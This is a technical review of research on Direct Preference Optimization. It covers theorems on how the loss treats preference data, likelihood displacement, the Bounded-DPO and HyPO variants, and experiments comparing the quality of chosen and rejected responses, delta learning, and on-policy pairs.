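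Chen and colleagues also study repeated rounds in which the current policy writes a share of the responses and a fixed source writes the rest. If preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, a large on-policy share combined with a weak KL penalty can make the policy oscillate without settling. If preferences form a consistent ranking, the same settings concentrate the policy on the top response. Replacing the reference model with the latest policy makes both problems worse. Chen and colleagues saw both patterns when they ran the update formula on 118 cyclic and 4,924 consistently ranked sets of four responses from Nvidia's HelpSteer data. They represented the policy as four probabilities and did not train a language model. Their analysis of DPO gives the same qualitative result.

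### Two theorems on coverage and density

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that a gradient step leaves the probability of a response unchanged if that response appears in no pair, however high its true reward. If the response does appear, its probability rises when its average win rate in the pool is above the rate that the implicit rewards predict, and falls when the win rate is below it. In the counting example, response a wins 80% of its comparisons and the policy initially predicts 50%, so a's probability rises. If the developer adds the 100 weaker comparisons after the policy has fitted the first set, the prediction is 80% but the new average is 60%, so a's probability falls.

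The proof treats the log-ratio of every response as a separate number that training can adjust on its own. Even under this assumption, the claim of no change is slightly too strong, because probabilities must add up to 1. If a, b and c again start at one third each, and training doubles the weight on a, halves the weight on b and leaves c's alone, the probabilities after rescaling are 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29. The probability of c has fallen even though c did not appear in a pair.

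The larger gap between the theorem and a real model is generalisation. A language model computes the probabilities of all responses from the same parameters, so a training step that raises the probability of one polite, well-organised answer will usually raise that of similar answers. Developers rely on this, since they train on tens or hundreds of thousands of prompts and want better answers to all the rest. But the theorem still applies in that DPO does not *directly* raise the probability of a good response missing from the pool. Any increase has to come through its resemblance to responses in the pool, and the loss does not measure whether that resemblance is a good guide to quality.

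The second theorem gives a formula for the best policy without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Write W(y) for how often y appears among the chosen responses to a prompt and L(y) for how often it appears among the rejected ones. Then, according to Pan and colleagues, the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × (W(y)/L(y))^(1/β).

If a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, the best policy doubles its weight at β = 1 and multiplies it by 1,024 at β = 0.1. If the reference model writes all the rejected responses and β = 1, the rejected distribution L equals the reference distribution π₀, the two cancel, and the best policy matches the distribution of chosen responses.

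Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and their experiments on quality support this. The formula does, however, let the policy exceed the average quality of the chosen responses by repeating the better ones more often. Suppose the reference model writes a good answer half the time, the rejected responses come from it, and two-thirds of the chosen responses are good. At β = 1, the best policy writes good answers two-thirds of the time. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the reference model's odds of a good answer by 1,024 and writes one 99.9% of the time. This is compatible with delta learning, in which the chosen responses may be no better than the policy's own.

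They also argue that the rejected responses matter less. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in regions where chosen responses are rare, the ratio W/L is small there for both sets, so the resulting policies are similar. This holds only if rejected responses are not even rarer in those regions. For example, a strange answer that makes up one in 1,000 of the chosen responses and one in 100,000 of the rejected ones has a ratio of 100, so the formula will raise its probability.

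The formula also assumes that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are independent draws. The counting example breaks this assumption, because b is rejected whenever a is chosen. There, a makes up 0.8 of the chosen responses and 0.2 of the rejected ones, and b makes up the rest. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a over b by (0.8/0.2) × (0.8/0.2) = 16, but the correct factor is 4. At β = 0.1, the formula gives a factor of about a trillion instead of about a million.

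Mixing sources generally breaks independence, even if each source satisfies it. Suppose half of a pool compares essays with other essays, and the other half compares one-line replies with other one-line replies. A chosen essay always comes with a rejected essay, so the two responses in a pair are not independent. The formula would still rank essays against one-line replies by their overall shares, although the pool contains no such comparisons and the loss does not determine that ranking. For augmented pools, the theorem gives a rough picture of which responses gain, but a developer could not use it to calculate by how much.

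Pan and colleagues show that when chosen responses come from a fixed set and rejected responses come from the current policy, DPO behaves almost like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with an added KL penalty. While margins are small, every pair has a weight near 0.5, and the downward pushes on the policy's own samples cancel out on average, because lowering all samples in proportion to their frequency leaves the distribution unchanged. In their test, the two methods scored within two points of each other on every benchmark. The approximation weakens as margins grow. At a margin of 1.3, the weight is 0.21 and the pushes no longer cancel.

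### Why the chosen response can lose probability

The worked pair from the derivation of the loss showed that DPO permits likelihood displacement, but not why training would produce it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trace it to pairs whose responses are too similar.

In the first and simplest experiment, each prompt held a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, DPO training used a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. This was repeated with ten different prompts.

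| Model | Preference trained | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", and variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and variants of "Sure" |

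Displacement is harmless when the probability lost by the chosen response goes to other ways of saying the same thing, as it did when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". It did damage when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" could end up saying "Yes".

The explanation lies in the last layer of the network. The model turns the text so far into a vector, and it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that vector and the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The subtraction removes whatever the two token vectors have in common, so the difference may point towards an unrelated token.

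For example, suppose each response is represented by two numbers, the first of which stands for agreement: "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, 1). A step of (0.5, 1) raises the score of "No" by 0.5, lowers that of "Never" by 0.75 and raises that of "Yes" by 1.5. "Yes" gains because "Never" is the stronger refusal, so moving away from it also moves towards agreement. If "No" starts with a probability of 0.90 and the other two with 0.05 each, then after four such steps "No" has fallen to 0.25 and "Yes" has risen to 0.75. The DPO loss has still gone down, because "No" has become much more likely relative to "Never".

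The probability of "Yes" rose steeply even though "Yes" appeared in no pair. This is an exception to the theorem that DPO leaves absent responses unchanged, and it comes entirely from the shared structure that the theorem omits.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). H⁺ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over every token of the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺, and it is high when the model represents the two responses alike. The derivation treats each internal vector as freely adjustable, which real networks don't allow, so the score needed an experimental test. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Chosen responses lost more probability when the pairs had higher scores,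 and gained probability when the pairs had the lowest scores. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, did not predict the effect. Pairs with long rejected responses tend to get high scores, so filtering by the raw score also changes the balance of lengths in the pool.

In the most serious result, safety training with DPO made two models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, and a judge model labelled refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs cut Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. No label in the pool favoured complying over refusing, but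 the comparisons between refusals lowered the probability of refusals in general.

Razin and colleagues prevented the drop and raised refusal rates by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Filtering stopped working when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs. They note that DPO usually improves general instruction-following, so displacement is probably harmless in many pools. The risk is greatest for on-policy pairs from a model that already behaves mostly as the developer wants, because its two responses to a prompt are likely to be close variants.

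### Two repairs to the loss

Instead of filtering the pool, other researchers have tried to change the loss so that it copes with the pool as it is. The simplest option is to add a supervised fine-tuning term. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking DPO* that, with common settings, this term pulls on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does. In their runs, it pushed the chosen responses towards a probability of 100% and the policy far from the reference model.

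Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from lowering the rejected response. Wherever the policy's probability of the rejected response appears, Bounded-DPO uses a blend of the policy and the reference model:

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log((λπ(y⁻) + (1 − λ)π₀(y⁻))/π₀(y⁻)) ).

With λ = 0.5, the blended probability can never drop below half the reference model's value. Once the rejected response is rare, making it rarer barely lowers the loss, so the loss can fall much further only if the chosen response becomes more likely. Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ times its original probability, or half of it at λ = 0.5. The proof covers a pool with one pair. In a larger pool, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the guarantee doesn't extend to every pair. Bounded-DPO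 also doesn't address the objection behind IPO, because its optimum for a single pair still gives the chosen response a probability of 1, whatever the value of β.

After training on UltraFeedback, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 27.2 on IFEval with Bounded-DPO and 25.3 with DPO, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 74.3 and 72.7. After training on a reasoning dataset, the smaller model scored 30.0 on GSM8K with Bounded-DPO and 27.5 with DPO. Bounded-DPO scored higher in all three comparisons, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, and differences of around two points are not far above the usual noise.

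HyPO (Hybrid-DPO), from *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different weakness. It concerns pairs for which the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The DPO weight on such a pair shrinks as soon as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. In the paper's example, β is 1, and the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is −3 under the reference model and −1 under the policy. The margin is therefore 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.12, although the policy is still more likely to produce the rejected response.

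HyPO replaces the reference model's difference with zero whenever it is negative:

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) − max(0, log π₀(y⁺) − log π₀(y⁻)) ] ).

In the example, the margin becomes −1 and the weight 0.73, so training continues to push the margin up. HyPO is identical to DPO on all other pairs. The affected pairs made up about 45% of UltraFeedback, even with a reference model that had already been through preference training.

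On four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, HyPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 3.8 to 10.4 points higher than DPO's. Besides changing the loss, the full HyPO recipe uses a better reference model and requires an extra margin on every pair. In tests on two Llama models, the full recipe beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points, of which the change to the loss alone accounted for 4.7. When the settings were otherwise identical, judges preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time.

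HyPO's extra pressure could become a drawback when a pool contains wrong labels or pairs long chosen responses with short rejected ones. If the reference model correctly prefers a response that a judge has rejected, HyPO pushes harder than DPO towards the mistake, a limitation that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who labels pairs by which model wrote them, and so reverses perhaps 30% of a reward model's choices, should expect many such cases. Long responses also have lower total log-probabilities than short ones because they contain more tokens, so a pair whose chosen response is the longer one usually falls under HyPO's rule. The loss then pushes the policy to make the long response more likely in total than the short one, which may be impossible, and the pair keeps nearly its full weight throughout training.

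The two possible trained policies for the worked pair show how the losses differ. One policy made both responses less likely, and the other made the chosen response more likely without changing the probability of the rejected one.

| Loss | Before training | Both responses fall | Chosen response rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| IPO | 25 | 64 | 64 |
| HyPO | 0.974 | 0.371 | 0.371 |
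| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.761 | 0.241 |

Only Bounded-DPO gives the two policies different losses. DPO, IPO and HyPO depend on the difference between the two log-probabilities, which is 8 for both policies, so none of them can rule out likelihood displacement. The IPO loss is higher for both policies than for the starting model because they have overshot its target. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in their experiments with IPO.

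### What theory cannot settle

These results mostly describe the policy with the lowest possible loss, and real training stops long before reaching it. For example, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use a length-normalised loss, where β = 5 and two responses of 500 tokens each give an effective β of 0.01. Fitting an 80% win rate would then require multiplying the odds of the preferred response over the other by 4¹⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits. The policy at the end of training depends on which pairs it fitted first, the learning rate and the number of steps, none of which appear in the formulas for the optimum.

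The theorems also cannot predict how much training on pairs from one source will affect responses to prompts from another. That depends on which responses the network represents as similar, which differs between models and changes during training. Razin and colleagues could predict which responses would gain probability when each response was a single token. For full-length responses, they could predict that the chosen response would lose probability, but generally not whether the responses that replaced it would be better or worse. They left that question to later work.

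The theory also takes the labels as given. In the counting example, 100 added pairs cut the best multiplier from a million to 58. That change corrected an error if the original judges were careless and the new labels were accurate, but it damaged a sound preference if the new labels came from a judge biased towards long answers. The loss has the same minimum in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an outside measure of the trained model.

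## Experiments on the quality of chosen and rejected responses

Theory leaves open how much the data matters compared with the algorithm, but experiments on trained models can measure this. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of a 13-billion-parameter model on 14 public preference datasets. The best dataset raised instruction-following and truthfulness scores by more than 8 points over the SFT model, while switching from DPO to PPO on the same data gained at most 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general use.

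Developers can improve preference data by raising the quality of the chosen responses or by widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. Two sets of experiments from 2025 seem to support opposite approaches. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters far more than the gap. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a model can improve by training on pairs in which both responses come from weaker models. Both teams ran their main experiments on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before preference training, so their results are easier to compare than most.

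### Five tiers of quality

Pan and colleagues gathered responses to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts from the original dataset, from the newer version made for Tülu 3, and from Mistral models. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored them. Each prompt ended up with five responses, labelled best, high, medium, low and worst, with average scores of −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54. The team then ran DPO on one combination of tiers at a time, with β = 0.1, and averaged each result over three runs.

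| Chosen / rejected | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 3.64 | 25.8 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 4.36 | 26.7 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 5.32 | 30.9 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 7.61 | 36.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 3.97 | 34.5 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 3.25 | 34.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
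| Best / high | 2.29 | 33.6 | 76.0 | 79.0 |

When the rejected response was always the worst one, raising the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points to the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by only 2.9 points, even though the rejected responses covered a wider range of reward scores (5.3 points, against 4.0 for the chosen responses). Pairing a low chosen response with the worst rejected one gave a win rate of 25.8%, while pairing the best chosen response with a low rejected one gave 34.5%, although the reward gap was nearly the same in both cases.

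The rejected response did have some effect. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend across their benchmarks, but on AlpacaEval 2 the win rate rose at every step as the rejected response got worse. The low-over-worst pool, whose chosen responses came from the second-lowest tier, also doubled the starting model's win rate, which is more than half of the largest gain in the table.

A smaller test used 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. The win rate varied by 5.7 points with the chosen tier and by 1.7 with the rejected tier. In this test, however, every pool lowered the IFEval score, from 74.3 to 72.7 at best and to 66.5 when low-tier responses were chosen over the worst ones. Poor chosen responses made the model worse at following precise instructions but still improved its conversation, at least as judged by AlpacaEval.

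### The gap by itself

Improving the chosen response while the rejected one stays the same also widens the quality gap between them, so the tier experiment cannot fully separate the effect of chosen quality from the effect of the gap. Pan and colleagues built six more pools from UltraFeedback to separate them. Some pairs of pools have similar gaps but different chosen quality, while others have identical chosen responses but different gaps.

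| What changed | Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen quality, large gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 | 8.7 |
| Chosen quality, small gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 | 7.1 |
| Gap only | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 | 1.4 |
| Gap only | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 | 0.8 |

Each extra point of chosen quality raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, while each extra point of gap between chosen and rejected responses raised it by less than one. Keeping the gap steady meant improving the rejected responses too, which did no visible harm. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from a wider gap at "constant" chosen quality, but the chosen scores in those comparisons differ by 1.4 and 0.6 points, which probably explains much of the effect.

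The plain SFT runs that Pan and colleagues used to test their theory can also be compared with the tier experiment. Further SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses, without any rejected responses, scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while ordinary DPO with the best response chosen and the worst rejected scored 36.5. The rejected responses therefore added almost nothing on that benchmark. They added more on IFEval, where DPO scored 77.4 and SFT scored 74.1, no better than the starting model.

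Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. But imitation works this well only if the chosen responses are better than what the model already writes. Geng and colleagues studied chosen responses that are no better than the model's own.

### Learning from two weak responses

The delta learning hypothesis holds that preference training on some pairs teaches a model to write better responses than the chosen one, even though SFT on the chosen response alone makes the model worse or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

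Geng and colleagues removed the strongest models' responses from UltraFeedback, including those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every remaining response came from a model that ranked below Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this pool, called UltraFeedback-Weak. The 8-billion-parameter model initially averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. The smaller model averaged 57.8 initially, 54.0 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO. The gains from DPO are small enough that noise could account for part of them, but the losses from SFT are far too large to be noise.

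The next experiment replaced quality with a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote responses with an exact number of headings, and a program checked the counts. The experimenters then trained the same model on 16,384 examples.

| Training | Headings in the training responses | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.9 |
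| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 2 rejected | 81.1 |
| DPO, reversed | 2 chosen, 3 rejected | 1.1 |
| DPO, no gap | 3 chosen, 3 rejected | 6.1 |

Before training, the model wrote about six headings per response, and no training response had more than three. SFT lowered the number towards that of the examples, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it far above anything in the examples. Reversing the labels reversed the effect, and pairs with equal counts changed almost nothing, so the cause must be the difference within each pair. This is the clearest evidence for the hypothesis because nobody had to judge quality. It also shows a danger of this training, since the model ended up putting nearly every word in bold, which no reader would want. The response with more headings is always preferred, so the pairs don't show when adding headings stops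 improving a response.

Geng and colleagues repeated the test with general quality instead of headings. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. They then used DPO to train the larger model to prefer its own answers, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same answers lowered the score to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The pattern matches the heading experiment, but a gain of 0.4 points is very small.

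### A recipe without strong models

In the larger test, Geng and colleagues applied delta learning to the whole Tülu 3 preference stage. The original recipe takes responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters and has GPT-4o rank them, which Geng and colleagues estimate cost about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the starting model but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected response from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. Their chosen responses averaged 3.98 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, compared with 4.44 for those in the original pool.

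| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.8 | 64.0 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 12.2 | 71.3 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| After DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 36.1 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| After DPO, original Tülu 3 pool | 32.8 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

The cheap pool performed about as well as the expensive one. Its 0.4-point lead means little because Geng and colleagues tried several pool sizes, learning rates and values of β, then took the best of five random seeds. The Tülu 3 developers also chose the best of several seeds. The recipe also worked on a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where the weak pairs raised the average score from 50.0 to 55.0 and the model's original preference pool raised it to 54.8.

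Qwen 2.5 3B is about as strong as the starting model on average but much better at MATH, a set of competition problems, so the rise there from 31.2 to 42.6 is no surprise. IFEval is better evidence for delta learning, because Qwen scores only 64.0, yet training on its responses raised the starting model from 71.3 to 78.6. GSM8K is also good evidence when the chosen responses come from Llama 3.2 3B and the rejected ones from Llama 3.2 1B. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7, just below the starting model's 76.0, and training on these pairs raised the starting model to 81.5.

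Labelling pairs by model size instead of using a judge made little difference. GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs matched the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and DPO on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9.

Geng and colleagues then varied the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. They formed all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each pairing supplied a pool with the larger model's responses as chosen. Average performance rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's scale, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 pool fell on the same curve.

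However, training on pairs of responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the starting model worse. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does most harm when both are much better than the starting model's own responses, since even the rejected response is then behaviour worth keeping.

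In the same pools, the gain from training levelled off once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as the starting model. Chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, which scores 11.4 points below the starting model on average, produced a gain of only about two points. Those from Qwen 3B, which roughly equals the starting model, produced nearly as large a gain as those from any larger model. Geng and colleagues compared only the best pool for each chosen model, which favoured larger models because they had more possible partners: the 72-billion-parameter model had six and the 1.5-billion-parameter model had one. The plateau is more convincing because the larger models did little better than Qwen 3B despite this advantage.

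### What else differs between two models

Training on a pool that labels responses by model size reinforces every consistent difference between the two models, including differences that aren't improvements. For example, jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, succeed more often on Qwen 3B than on Qwen 1.5B. The models' average jailbreak resistance scores are 57.6 and 71.1 respectively, where higher is safer. The Tülu model's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on their response pairs, although it refused plain unsafe requests as often as before.

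Geng and colleagues suggest that the chosen responses in these pairs resisted jailbreaks less than the rejected ones. That can be only part of the explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 3.2 1B, yet training on pairs from those two models also lowered resistance, to 82.0. The original Tülu 3 pool lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues attribute the general decline to the prompts that all these pools share.

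The rejected responses from Qwen 1.5B were also longer, averaging 777 tokens compared with 709 for the chosen responses from Qwen 3B. In the original Tülu 3 pool, chosen and rejected responses were almost equal in length. Very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, so the policy may have learned partly to avoid this repetition. Curci and colleagues later examined how such regular differences limit delta learning.

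### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the correct answer is yes or no depending on which side of a fixed plane the input lies on. A vector θ* at right angles to the plane represents the correct rule. Every model is also a vector, and its error rate is its angle from θ* divided by 180 degrees, so a model with 80% accuracy is 36 degrees from θ*.

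A student model trains on the answers of two teachers. The more accurate teacher's answer is always chosen and the other's is always rejected, even when the rejected answer is the correct one. The loss is a simplified version of preference training with no reference model:

−[ log p(chosen answer) − log p(rejected answer) ].

When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student doesn't change. Averaged over all inputs, a training step moves the student in the direction θc − θr, where θc and θr are the vectors of the better and worse teacher, each scaled to length 1.

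Write αc, αr and α₀ for the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with θ*. The part of θc − θr that lies along θ* has length αc − αr. This is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however weak both are. The rest of θc − θr comes from the teachers' errors, and it does harm if it reinforces the student's own. Training improves the student at first if

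(αc − αr)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap,

where the overlap measures how far the difference in the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that in more than 2,000 dimensions at least 90% of teacher pairs would help.

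However, the improvement can be tiny. If the errors of all three models in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student peaks at 80.2% and then declines. With unlimited training it would end at 57%, below both teachers, so the proof depends on stopping early. The theorem explains how two weak teachers can supply a useful direction, but it doesn't explain a language model's six-point gain, because the model's errors are not random and each teacher may be better than the student at something.

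### Whether the two findings conflict

The ceiling that Pan and colleagues describe, in which the quality of the chosen responses limits the trained model's performance, does not hold strictly. The heading experiment exceeded it by a factor of 27. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 17.8, and the model trained on its responses scored 36.1, about the same as the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got from their best pool. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different prompts, numbers of pairs and methods of generating answers. But if the chosen responses capped performance, responses from a 3-billion-parameter model should not have been enough to reach the same level.

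The weaker claim, that better chosen responses help more than worse rejected ones, is harder to dismiss, but whether it holds depends partly on the metric. Pan and colleagues rely mostly on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code. In the UltraFeedback tier experiment, the large asymmetry on AlpacaEval 2 nearly disappears in the average of the other four benchmarks. Raising the chosen tier adds 2.9 points to that average, and changing the rejected tier shifts it across a range of 2.2 points. On Open Assistant 2 the asymmetry remains, with ranges of 2.4 points for chosen responses and 0.5 for rejected ones.

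The two teams may also have tested different ranges of quality. Geng and colleagues found that chosen quality stops mattering once it reaches the level of the model in training. Many of UltraFeedback's original responses come from 2023 models that are weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the rise from low to high in the tier experiment could lie below that level. The rise from high to best, which added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, fits this explanation less well. Pan and colleagues give no reward score for the starting model's own responses, so it is unclear which tiers were better than those responses. The gaps between chosen and rejected responses are also hard to compare, because one team measured them with the Skywork reward model and the other on GPT-4o's five-point scale. If the smallest gap in the Skywork experiments was already beyond the point where the effect levels off, both teams should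 have found that widening it further did little.

Pan and colleagues' experiments also define "quality" as the Skywork reward model's score. They support this choice with a test on 10,000 prompts where the reward model and a language-model judge ranked the responses differently. DPO on the reward model's selections produced the better model. This is good evidence that the scores are useful, but the best tier may still have a style that both the reward model and AlpacaEval's judge happen to score highly.

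Something similar may be happening in Geng and colleagues' own results. Qwen 3B and Llama 3B have almost the same AlpacaEval 2 scores, 17.8 and 18.7, and each is about 10 points ahead of the smaller model that supplied its rejected responses. Yet the starting model scored 36.1 after training on the pool from the Qwen models and 24.9 after training on the pool from the Llama models. Neither chosen quality nor the gap, as this benchmark measures them, can explain this 11-point difference. It is as large as the whole effect of chosen quality in the tier experiment, where changing tiers may also have changed which models wrote the responses.

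An older result supports the view that generator strength alone is a poor guide to the quality of a pool. Ivison and colleagues divided UltraFeedback's generators into strong, middle and weak groups and built a pool of 10,000 pairs from each, using GPT-4's scores to choose the better response. The average score was 56.8 before DPO, and rose to 57.3 with the strong pool, 58.1 with the middle pool and 57.5 with the weak pool. These gains are so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the pools.

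### The same question for reasoning models

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested delta learning on mathematics problems with Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of steps before its answer. A program can often check whether such answers are correct. One pool paired correct solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 with its incorrect ones. The other paired solutions by s1-7B with solutions by s1-3B, regardless of correctness. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, s1-7B solves 18.5% and Nemotron-8B already solves 61.0%.

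DPO on either pool improved Nemotron-8B by a similar amount. SFT on the s1-7B solutions made the model worse, while SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions made it better. These results closely match those of Geng and colleagues, who used a different kind of model and task.

Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected solutions and took the chosen ones from six increasingly capable models, up to Nemotron-49B. Scores in mathematics hardly changed, but scores in science and coding, which the training problems did not cover, rose steadily. They attribute the gains to the wider quality gap, and a judge model did find that the advantage of the chosen solutions had grown. But the design is the same as in Pan and colleagues' worst-always-rejected experiment. With the rejected source fixed, a better chosen model raises both chosen quality and the gap, so either could explain the result.

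To find out which differences within a pair matter, they also had the judge model rate each solution on five qualities, including correct arithmetic and step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before). Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in ratings worked about as well as training on the full set of 16,500. Step coherence was the most reliable quality for choosing pairs, but it is hard to separate from having a sensible overall plan, because the top 1,000 pairs for each of these two qualities overlapped by 87%.

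In one experiment, Nemotron-4B wrote all the solutions, and the pools covered every combination of correct and incorrect answers for the same 3,500 problems. Nemotron-8B averaged 71.1 in mathematics before training. Pairs with a correct answer chosen and an incorrect one rejected raised its average to 73.0, while pairs of two incorrect answers raised it to 71.9. The model improved even when the chosen answer was always incorrect and the rejected one correct.

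Lee and colleagues infer that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That may be true, but if the signal comes from differences within pairs, reversing the labels should usually make the model worse, as it did in both of Geng and colleagues' controlled experiments. Lee and colleagues did not train on randomly labelled pairs, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from DPO on mathematical text in general. They also kept the best checkpoint from each run, which tends to lift every pool's score slightly above the starting score.

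## Experiments that add pairs to a pool

Most experiments on response quality swap responses inside a pool of fixed size. Developers more often enlarge the pool, which adds training steps, dilutes the original pairs and brings in new content. Any of these changes could explain a better model. To isolate the effect of the new content, an experimenter can replace old pairs with new ones, keeping the pool the same size, or compare adding new pairs with adding an equal number of duplicates.

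### On-policy pairs

Pan and colleagues tested on-policy responses by replacing responses in existing pairs. They picked 10% or 20% of their UltraFeedback prompts at random, had the starting model write eight new responses to each, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. If this new response beat the existing chosen response, it became the chosen one and the old chosen response became the rejected one. Otherwise, the new response became the rejected one. They dropped the old rejected response either way, so the number of pairs stayed the same and every run took about 2,600 steps.

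| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 56.2 | 80.0 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

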